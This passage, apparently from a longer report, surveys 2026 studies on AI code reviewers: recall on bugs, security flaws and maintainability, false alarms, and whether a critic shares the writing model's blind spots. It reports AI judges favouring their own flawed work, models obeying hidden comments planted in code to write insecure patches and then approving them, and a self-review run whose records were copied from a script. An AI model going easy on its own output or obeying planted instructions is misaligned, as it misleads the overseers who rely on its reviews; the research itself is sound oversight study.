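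Critics may often miss defects because the description does not settle what the program should do. Of Dong's 110 defective programs, 57 were not flagged in any of the twenty readings by three models. Two model raters agreed that in 44 of the 57, the description did not settle what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. Only two were cases where the description settled it but the visible tests did not try that input.

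The figure of 44 is not robust. In an earlier classification, where the first question was whether the visible tests covered the failing input, 46 of the same 57 were attributed to untested inputs. A third model, given a slightly different question, rated the description as unsettled for 38 of the 57, but it gave the same answer both times for only seven of the eleven programs it rated twice. An AI agent designed the study and was one of the two original raters, and no human rated anything. Critics can still find defects when the description has gaps. The third model rated the description as unsettled in 23 of 53 cases where a critic had flagged the program, compared with 43 of 68 where it had not.

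To fill the gaps, Dong had a model add a rule to the description for 32 of the missed programs. The model could see the failing inputs but not the right answers. With the added rule, the critic identified the defect in 9 of the 32 programs. It identified none with the original description or with a control passage of the same length added. In the other 23, the new rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five programming problems, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the critic lacked information more than skill.

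Shen and colleagues met the same difficulty in larger code. A model judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. The issue may not require it for 32, the answer was unclear for 14, and the remaining 3 had no failing test. Opus at high effort accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Without the 32, it accepted 8 of 23, or 35 per cent. That is better than the 45 per cent it accepted across all 55, but still poor for a reviewer that has the whole repository and can run tests. The 35 per cent figure also rests on a small number of patches and one model's reading of the issues.

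A patch can fail a test that goes beyond the written requirement for a trivial reason or a serious one. Shen and colleagues reclassified seven patches from wrong to correct because the failing test depended on a detail of the official fix that wouldn't matter to users, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. But users also rely on behaviour that no issue describes, and a patch that breaks it contains a latent defect. The critic can also object to behaviour that is correct, as it did in the invoice example, where the company wanted the limit. If the rule about old invoices exists only in someone's memory, the critic can't learn which behaviour is right through more effort or more readings.

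A critic can still describe the behaviour and leave the decision to someone who knows. Shen and colleagues had models sort the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. In 111 of them, the reviewer had described the defect that the stronger tests check but decided that it didn't justify a rejection. For Opus at high effort, 22 reviews named the defect and rejected the patch, and another 14 named it but accepted the patch. A person who read all the comments would have come across the defect in 36 of 55 wrong patches, or 65 per cent, while someone who looked only at the verdicts would have stopped 30. No person checked this sorting, and a remark inside an approval is easy to skip. But when a requirement was never written down, a comment such as "this still accepts the integer 1" may be the most a critic can offer, and only a reader who knows what the software is for can say whether it matters.

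## Do critics find security flaws and maintainability problems as well as bugs?

Most of the defects counted so far were bugs that a stronger set of tests exposed. Security flaws and maintainability problems are harder to count because they often do no harm until much later. In the largest test from autumn 2026, the best critics found about three-quarters of known security flaws in big public projects. There is less evidence on maintainability, and it is less encouraging, though part of it comes from an old model.

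### Changes that introduced a vulnerability

In early 2025, a preview version of GitHub's AI code reviewer identified no critical vulnerabilities in a test on deliberately insecure code. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave it seven sets of code containing hundreds of documented flaws. It wrote fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or style. It missed SQL injection (input that a database executes as a command), cross-site scripting (input that runs as code in another user's browser) and memory errors in C. Amro and Alalfi give no false-alarm rate, but so few comments can't include many false alarms.

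The test was harsh in that some pull requests contained around a thousand files. The reviewer also skipped a configuration file in which Copilot's chat assistant found vulnerabilities when asked, so it performed worse than the available technology allowed. GitHub has since rebuilt the reviewer to search the repository, so the test result is now useful mainly as a baseline.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding test. Eight models reviewed 265 real changes to nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. All but seven of the changes had introduced a vulnerability that was later reported and fixed; the other seven were repairs that had left one in place. The projects had merged all of the changes, so these were true latent defects.

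The models could read the change, its description and the whole repository, but had no description of the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained how the flaw arises and which safeguard fails. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, judged the findings. An older model agreed with 97 per cent of its verdicts.

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Memory-safety flaws found | Logic errors found | Findings per change |
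|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78%) | 84% | 70% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 (76%) | 82% | 67% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (75%) | 86% | 63% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74%) | 86% | 62% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59%) | 69% | 44% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 (56%) | 70% | 43% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 (55%) | 69% | 44% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32%) | 40% | 19% | 2.2 |

The top four models are too close to rank. Every model did better on memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, than on logic errors, where each operation is legal but the program does the wrong thing. Recall fell from 70 per cent when the explanation of a flaw involved one file to 39 per cent when it involved five or more.

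Critics have improved quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that the older GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Memory could explain some of the high scores, since the training data of Opus and Grok covers the whole period in which the projects fixed these flaws. Yang and colleagues were able to check five other models for this. Four did somewhat worse on flaws fixed after their training data ended, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

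### A company's own flaws

Flaws in a private codebase look harder to find. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) replayed 40 pull requests that had introduced confirmed vulnerabilities at Airbnb. GPT-5.5 found 21 of the 40 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 13 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 7. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged all the findings, and nobody has checked whether it favoured its own.

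These models are older than the leaders in the previous test, which probably explains part of the difference. The instructions also differed. Yang and colleagues asked most of their models to report every plausible failure and state any uncertainty. Airbnb's reviewer runs on real pull requests, with instructions to miss a theoretical problem rather than add noise. When a model missed the flaw, it usually reported nothing. Opus 4.7 opened no files on 12 of the 40 changes, typically small ones such as a single altered parameter.

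The same models found more when Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave them a list of existing files and told them to audit the code thoroughly. Sonnet's recall was 71 per cent on that task and 32 per cent on pull requests, though the two sets of flaws were not identical. A critic could therefore find some of the flaws it misses in review if it were given different instructions, but it would also make more comments.

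In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both flagged the same odd piece of code. Sonnet described it only as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 found that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation on another user's behalf without logging in. A developer would probably ignore Sonnet's comment but act on GPT-5.5's.

All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- errors in business rules, and requests that exhaust the system's resources
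- outside libraries with known vulnerabilities
- replies that include data the company treats as internal
- unsafe input that passes through several services before it does harm

Finding some security flaws requires facts that the code doesn't contain. A critic can't tell that version 2.3 of a library is dangerous without a list of known vulnerabilities, or that a field called "region" is confidential unless somebody has written that down.

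### The right file and the wrong flaw

A critic can also warn about a vulnerable change for the wrong reason. In 68 per cent of the misses that Yang and colleagues classified, the model had reported a problem in a file containing the flaw, but the judge decided it was a different problem. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. All eight models commented on the file. Four reported a memory leak, and the three GPT models reported a logic bug. A leak only wastes memory, and a developer who believed that warning could fix the supposed leak but leave the vulnerability in place. She might also notice the real flaw while checking those lines, but the study didn't test this because it included no human reviewers.

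In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer. They counted a pull request as blocked if CodeRabbit reported a critical or major security problem. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable pull requests but named the actual vulnerability in only 16. In one real case, the program accepted an identifier from the user without checking that it belonged to the user's project. An AI reviewer blocked the change because of how the page displayed secrets. Fixing only the display would have left one project's data open to another.

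CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 13 of 17 cases where the unsafe behaviour was visible in the code, but in only 3 of 14 where the code lacked a check it should have had. A missing check has no line of code to flag, so the critic has to infer that one is needed, perhaps from a similar function elsewhere that has one. In seven cases, the necessary evidence was outside the files that the pull request changed, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws.

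Chen and colleagues built their own reviewer, PRGuard, which gathers related functions for comparison before it looks for flaws. Running on a DeepSeek model, it identified 9 of the 14 missing safeguards. That comparison favours PRGuard, because 12 of the 31 test cases were flaws that PRGuard had found when running on GPT-5.5. A separate set of 37 pull requests deleted or weakened an existing safeguard, so the change itself showed what was missing. PRGuard identified all 37 of these flaws with either model.

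### False alarms when flaws are rare

None of these studies measures precision on ordinary pull requests. Yang and colleagues come closest, because they also had each model review a repaired version of every change. GLM 5.3 reported at least one problem in 264 of the 265 vulnerable changes and in 97 per cent of the repaired ones. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 98 and 85 per cent. Some findings on the repaired code may be real flaws of another kind. Even so, a developer can tell little about whether a change is dangerous from the fact that a critic raised a security concern, and has to read the concern itself.

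Chen and colleagues tested PRGuard on 50 corrected pull requests, and with the DeepSeek model it blocked 4. It also blocked 49 of 63 vulnerable ones. An 8 per cent false-alarm rate sounds tolerable, but suppose that one pull request in a hundred introduces a vulnerability. Out of 1,000:

vulnerable pull requests blocked: 10 × 49/63 ≈ 8
sound pull requests blocked: 990 × 4/50 ≈ 79

Ten out of eleven blocks would be mistaken. The real proportion is probably lower, because every corrected pull request in the test dealt with security-sensitive code and most everyday changes don't. But when flaws are this rare, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. (CodeRabbit blocked none of the six corrected pull requests on which Chen and colleagues ran it, too few to estimate a rate.)

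Products designed for security review handle this trade-off in different ways. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws collected by Yang and colleagues than ordinary Codex did with the same underlying model, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code system found 7.7 points more than Opus 5.5 alone, but it cost about ten times as much and produced an average of 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. It also found six flaws that none of the eight models had found without it, but each was in a report of 14 to 32 findings, and the developer would have had to pick it out.

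### What human reviewers ask for

Maintainability problems have no equivalent of a confirmed vulnerability, so researchers usually compare a critic with human reviewers. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 improvements that people had requested on 179 pull requests in Java and Python projects. About 60 per cent of the requests were for refactoring, which changes how code is written without changing what it does. The rest concerned matters such as bugs, documentation and tests. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review the same files.

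ChatGPT made about 2.4 times as many suggestions as the human reviewers but repeated only 45 of their 447 requests, or 10 per cent. The share rises to 23 per cent if it includes comments that identified the same kind of problem in the same place but were vague or proposed another solution. ChatGPT exactly matched 8 per cent of the refactoring requests, so it did only slightly worse on maintainability than overall.

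In one simple case, a developer had changed a setting's value type from `Time` to `Duration`, but the setting's name still ended in "TIME". The human reviewer asked for a new name, but ChatGPT did not comment. The researchers also asked ChatGPT specifically about three kinds of issue it had always missed, including functions that needed new names, and it answered "ok" every time.

The researchers also examined 292 of the points that only ChatGPT had raised. They judged 115 (about 40 per cent) meaningful, 68 not meaningful, and 86 too general to act on. They didn't know the projects well enough to judge the other 23. The meaningful points included a bug that the human review had missed, in which a program shortened one list and stored the result under another list's name.

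The 10 per cent figure measures agreement with human reviewers rather than recall, because reviewers don't list every problem. Two reviewers of the same pull request might well ask for different things. Crupi and colleagues didn't measure how often a second reviewer would have repeated the first one's requests, so it is hard to say how bad 10 per cent is. The result is good evidence that in 2024 a critic could add to a human review but couldn't replace it. Because the model is several generations old and saw only one changed file at a time, the result is weak evidence about current critics.

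*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* reports that developers who replied to CodeRabbit's comments rejected 56 per cent of those about function and 57 per cent of those about maintainability. The comments about function were more often wrong, while the usual objection to a comment about maintainability was that the project does things another way.

### What the code doesn't show

Suppose that the pull request for downloading invoices, used as an example earlier, adds a new library for producing PDF files. The library works and all the tests pass. Whether the project needs it depends on several things:

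1. The project may already include a library that does the same job. A critic that searches the repository can find this out.
2. The team may have removed this very library two years ago because nobody was maintaining it. The reasons will be in an old discussion, if they are anywhere.
3. The team may plan to hand invoicing to another company next spring, in which case a quick solution is good enough. That may exist only in a manager's head.

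Duplicated code is the easiest of these problems for a critic to find, because the original is in the repository. But flagging it is a false alarm if the team copied a function on purpose so that the two versions could develop separately. Design problems are the hardest to find. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) likewise concludes that models may help less where ease of change depends on informed design decisions than where it depends on surface edits.

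*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a project's history helps with code review. Linux developers discuss proposed changes on public mailing lists, which preserve their reasoning. Language models classified a sample of 600 discussions about memory management and found a choice between reasonable designs in about 60 per cent. In about 34 per cent, an earlier discussion had already dealt with a similar problem. One patch, for example, had to clear a large block of memory. Two existing functions could do this correctly, but one was faster and the other paused regularly to let other programs run. Developers had debated the same trade-off over a different patch in April 2025.

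Zhou and colleagues extracted such decisions from old discussions and gave the relevant ones to a critic. They then tested it on 72 sets of patches in which human reviewers had raised 79 design trade-offs. The score was F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best existing reviewer scored 0.213. The critic with extracted decisions scored 0.259, which is about what a critic with precision and recall of 26 per cent each would score. Critics that could search the original emails scored no higher than 0.213, so access to the history was not enough without some work to make it usable. The largest part of the improvement came from having the critic plan its review and check its conclusions, rather than from the past decisions. A sensible trade-off raised by the critic also counts as an error if no human reviewer mentioned it, so the critic may perform better than 0.259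 suggests.

Additional context can make an AI reviewer worse. When Crupi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the description of each pull request, all the changed files and the files they import, its matches with human requests fell from 10 to 4 per cent. It approved 56 per cent of the pull requests without comment, up from 4 per cent. A newer model would probably handle long inputs better, but GitHub's engineers had a related problem in 2026 when their AI reviewer read too widely.

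### Replaying past incidents

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested a critic on changes that had contributed to past incidents, whereas all these studies use somebody's judgement or a known flaw as the standard. Its engineers reconstructed the pull requests and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review each one as if it were new. They then asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that the engineers said yes for more than ten incidents, about 22 per cent of those examined. That implies a sample of around 50.

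Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so Codex found problems they had missed. Its useful comments often concerned parts of the system that the pull request didn't touch, or missing tests where one service depended on another. This is the most direct evidence here that a critic could prevent real damage. It also covers defects that don't belong to a single category, since a change that is correct by itself can cause an incident by breaking an assumption elsewhere.

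The 22 per cent figure is nevertheless probably too high. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they read the comments. A remark such as "this may affect services that call this function" looks like a clear warning after an outage, but a busy developer might have dismissed it during the review. OpenAI also sells Codex, and its account is a customer story with no description of how the incidents were chosen. Hindsight matters less for the comparison with other tools. All of them did worse, but OpenAI doesn't give their results.

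The account doesn't report false alarms either, and the replay couldn't measure them because it included only changes that had caused incidents. A fairer test would mix in harmless pull requests from the same weeks and have engineers judge the comments without knowing which changes had caused incidents. Datadog's engineers said Codex's comments were worth reading, unlike those of earlier tools, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a count of false alarms.

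### Which comments can anyone check?

Bugs, security flaws and maintainability problems differ in what it takes to prove a critic's comment right, and this affects how well developers can train a critic to find them.

| Defect | What can confirm the comment | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the repair | during review, if the intended behaviour is clear |
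| Security flaw | a demonstration that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one; sometimes also a rule about who may do what | during review, if somebody knows what to try |
| Maintainability problem | a search for existing copies; otherwise, what later changes to the code cost | for most problems, months or years later |

A program can verify bugs, so a critic can practise on thousands of examples with reliable answers. Programs can verify many security flaws too. Yang and colleagues confirmed 217 of their 265 cases mechanically, mostly by running the same input on the code before the flaw appeared, while it was present and after it was repaired. The other 48 needed human judgement, for instance because the flaw depended on the timing of two operations.

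Memory errors are particularly easy to check automatically because standard tools can detect them when the program runs. A missing permission check is harder to detect because the program runs normally and the result is wrong only because it breaks an access rule. Averaged over the eight models, the critics' recall was also higher for memory-safety flaws (73 per cent) than for logic errors (52 per cent). Better training data on memory flaws might explain the gap, but logic errors may also just be harder to find.

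Maintainability has no comparable check. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists the outcomes that would count as evidence, such as later defects, rework effort and how often developers revert changes. It finds much less evidence of this kind than of immediate task success. Training a critic on such outcomes would be slow. They would also be hard to interpret, since a function that caused no trouble for a year may have been well written or may just not have needed changing.

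Developers therefore have to train critics of maintainability on people's opinions, either ratings of the critic's comments or requests from old reviews. Opinions are a noisier signal than tests, as the disagreements among CriticGPT's contractors showed. A critic trained on old reviews would also learn to miss the problems those reviewers habitually overlooked. Some aspects of maintainability can be tested automatically, and *Needle in the Repo* (2026) checks whether a model's working change also leaves the code easy to maintain. Developers could train a critic on examples like these, although it would not learn a particular team's plans from them.

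## Does a critic share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code?

A second reviewer helps only with the defects that the first one misses. If both tend to miss the same ones, the second review adds little, even if it would be a good review by itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two language models that judge the same claims, and it applies equally to two reviewers of code. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second reviewer miss a defect, and let r be the correlation between their misses:

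chance that both miss it = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a defect if their misses are unrelated, and the second adds the effect of any correlation between their misses. With miss rates of a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, both reviewers miss 20 per cent of defects when r = 0 and about 32 per cent when r = 0.5. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed, and both miss 40 per cent.

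The generator can take the place of the first reviewer. Suppose it gets about 40 per cent of the tricky points in a task wrong and the critic gets about 50 per cent wrong. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5, both are wrong on about 32 per cent of the points. The critic is therefore wrong on about 80 per cent (0.32/0.40) of the points that the generator got wrong. A mistake by the critic lets a defect through only on points that the generator got wrong.

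A correlation between the critic's blind spots and the generator's could have two causes. Both may lack the knowledge to recognise a flaw (shared ignorance), or the critic may recognise it in others' code but go easier on its own (favouritism). Hiding who wrote the code might reduce favouritism but would not fix shared ignorance.

### Wrong in the same way

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did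 pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages are not values of r, because they leave out questions that only one of the models got wrong. They still matter for review because a critic will at least object to something if its mistake differs from the generator's, but not if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues showed the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because the key contained some of their mistakes, and lowered the scores of stronger models, whose right answers were marked wrong where the judging model had erred.

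Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions just by both being right. Their measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

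The researchers then had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent correct against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. So even a judge that doesn't mark its own work can favour models that make similar mistakes.

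Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, using another company's model as the critic protects less against shared blind spots now than it did in 2024. Some of the trend could come from errors in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. The judges in these experiments had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas a code critic can often run the code.

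There is less evidence about code, but it supports the same conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that different models had written for the same task. One task was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Two small models had written half of these programs. A reviewer with the same idea of how to solve the problem would probably have approved all of them.

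### Rules that the critic doesn't know

A critic should be most likely to share the coding model's ignorance where the right behaviour depends on a specialist rule that rarely appears in training data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this with three sets of five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. A model reviewed every function five times without a specification.

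The first set contained textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error and a mistake in the leap-year rule. Claude wrote the code and, as the critic, caught every bug in every run. Using the same model for both roles did no harm here, because any model can detect these mistakes.

The bugs in the second set broke conventions of particular trades. Claude caught three of them every time, perhaps because the code itself looked suspicious. One function divided by a fixed 365 days, which many programmers would question even without knowing the convention. Claude caught a mistake about share options in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth bug, a function that interpolated interest rates linearly, although bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the calculation correct.

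Zietsman added reviewers from other companies for the third set. Amazon Q ran on Amazon's adapted version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Rule that the function broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| when a trading day for natural gas begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
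| which medical codes may be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| how to check a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| how to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. In every run, Claude's output gave the swapped values as the official ones. Gemini did not make this mistake, so adding it to Claude would have caught this bug, but no combination of the four models would have caught the medical one.

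A model's company did not predict well what the model would miss. Claude and GPT-5.4, which come from different companies, had identical results on all five functions, while the two models with an Anthropic base differed on two of them. Five functions are far too few to estimate a correlation, and they were chosen to test this idea. Small clues also changed the results. When Zietsman removed an unused import from the gas function, Amazon Q's catches fell from five to two.

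In the first version of the second set, the comments at the top of the functions accidentally stated the conventions, so the critic could check the code against the comments. Zietsman had to rewrite them to test what the critic knew on its own. Writing down a rule can therefore help a critic more than adding a second critic that doesn't know the rule either.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

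Favouritism is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so, or may be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for both possibilities in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model and had the judge vote again. If the judge still voted for the wrong answer, favouritism could not be the reason.

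On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5 per cent of the vote on average, 7.6 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so the figure is not evidence that it favoured its own work. Across all the replicated experiments, difficulty in judging explained an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B did show real bias when judging answers to open-ended requests, favouring its own inferior answers over those of other models by 22.9 percentage points.

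All the judges in that study are now old, and research from the second half of 2026 gives mixed results for newer ones:

| Study | What the judges assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *M-GATE* | translations | negligible self-preference in Anthropic's and OpenAI's judges after allowing for quality; concentrated in Google's |
| *PADMÉ* | records of AI agents' work | no systematic self-preference |
| *CSWBench* | creative writing in mixed languages | judges favoured their own outputs and those of related models about equally |
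| *PRIMEAPE* | answers in several languages | excess preference for the judge's own family in most pairs |

The differences in method matter as much as the differences in task. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared each judge with human labels and with six unrelated judges, so the bias it found is unlikely to come from the judge's own model family writing better answers. In *PADMÉ* (2026), one judge was 15.7 points less accurate on its own model's records than on others, but those records were harder for judges in general, which shows how easily difficulty can be mistaken for bias. *M-GATE* (2026) could detect only biases that differed between its three judges, so it would have missed a preference they all shared. If the result in *CSWBench* (2026) carries over to code, replacing a critic with another model from the same company would not remove the bias.

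The clearest result for code is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), where judges marked programs against a list of criteria. The paper measures self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 mean the judge favours its own work. The ratio reached 1.88 for programs that judges recognised as their own. It also stayed above 1 for the outputs that each judge found most predictable, so familiarity with the style doesn't fully explain the bias.

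Where code appears in a conversation can affect a model's review of it more than whether the model wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software projects and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. Each model rated its patches both in the conversation where it wrote them and in a new session, as if a user had supplied them. They measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Compared with the new session, ratings rose mostly for failed patches and less for good ones.

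In another test, the code contained hidden comments with instructions to do something insecure, and the researchers kept only the patches in which the model complied. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own earlier work. Explicitly telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and more reasoning didn't reliably help.

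This kind of favouritism is therefore easy to avoid. It affects a coding agent that checks its own patch before submitting it, but not a reviewer that starts afresh from a pull request. However, critics did much worse than the score of 0.99 would suggest on the wrong patches described earlier that had already passed a project's tests, even though they reviewed them in new sessions.

### Swapping the writer and the reviewer

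Researchers have to test several pairings on the same work to see whether a different model makes a better critic. The CrossAudit comparison described earlier could not do this cleanly because its models ran at different settings. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run anything. It then submitted a final program, which could be the draft unchanged, and hidden tests checked whether that program was correct.

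| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Failed drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failures, which it could not have done if it were blind to its own mistakes. Some of these repairs may just be lucky second attempts, since the study had no condition in which GPT-5.5 wrote a new program without seeing the draft. Claude repaired five more, a difference small enough to be chance.

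Claude's ten failed programs are the harder test of whether an outsider sees more. GPT-5.5 repaired three of them, as many as Claude did. Its reviews made things worse because it raised more false alarms than Claude and acted on them, breaking 13 working programs. In one, it replaced a correct method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed. A critic that only writes comments would do less damage, because the author could refuse the change.

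The gap in ability between the two models explains most of the results in this table. Claude was much better at the problems, and its reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts brought the success rate close to what Claude achieved by writing the programs itself. No combination beat Claude alone, which also cost about half as much as having it review GPT-5.5's drafts. Xiang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the difference in success rates is caused by which model writes and which reviews. The difference between the two mixed orders, 89.7 versus 82.8 per cent, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

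### Counting what two reviews find together

A team that already has one review needs to know what a second would add. Two runs of one model can find different defects, so a second model's new findings may not come from its being a different model. In a test reported in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same code change, and each found defects that the other missed. The paper acknowledges that run-to-run variation could account for the difference, because neither model reviewed the change twice.

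*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) included the repeat runs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, 10 of them programs and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in new sessions.

In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7 per cent. This difference is statistically significant and supports adding an outside model. The counts also give the correlation between the two models' misses. Claude missed 94 of the 150 (0.627), GPT-5.4 missed 86 (0.573), and both missed 65 (0.433):

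0.433 = 0.627 × 0.573 + r × 0.239, so r ≈ 0.31

If the two models' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors instead of 65. Most of these shared misses still arose because each model missed more than half of the errors on its own.

GPT-5.4 may also have helped simply by being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every session had worked, Song found that one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together caught 82 of 145 errors, while two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, a difference that could be chance. The experiment shows that replacing one of two Claude reviews with one by GPT-5.4 helped, but not that using different models was the reason.

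Other results in the study suggest that sessions with different models overlap somewhat less in the errors they find than sessions with the same model. Two Claude sessions shared 52 per cent of the errors they found between them and two GPT-5.4 sessions shared 59 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for one session of each. But the overlap also depends on how many errors each session finds.

Claude, which had written the ten programs, was the better critic of them. It scored 40.7 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 with the same instructions and 37.2 when it also saw the original request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, scoring about 41 to Claude's 24.5. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Reviewing in a new session rather than the original conversation raised Claude's overall F1 by only 1.5 points, which was not significant. That is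 a much smaller benefit than Khullar and colleagues' results suggest, though the reviewers in the original conversation had also seen the request.

Song reports serious problems with the study's records. Claude's reviews survive only as summaries that another session wrote into files, so they cannot be checked against the original output. In one run in which Claude reviewed its own work, 92 per cent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run, but the remaining Claude records are unverified. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, partly by comparing its words with descriptions in Korean. Since 20 of Claude's 30 first-run reviews were in English, the matcher may have undercounted the errors Claude found and so made the outside model look more useful. It could also count an error as found if a comment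 only pointed to the right line.

Claude also planted the errors on request, whereas a test of shared blind spots needs mistakes that it made without noticing.

### Critics that write tests

When a critic writes tests instead of comments, nobody has to judge whether it is right. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, used this approach to compare a critic from the same company as the model that wrote the original tests with a critic from another company. A program made many small changes to working code, each introducing a defect. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for the code. A critic then received a list of the defects those tests missed and wrote more tests to catch them.

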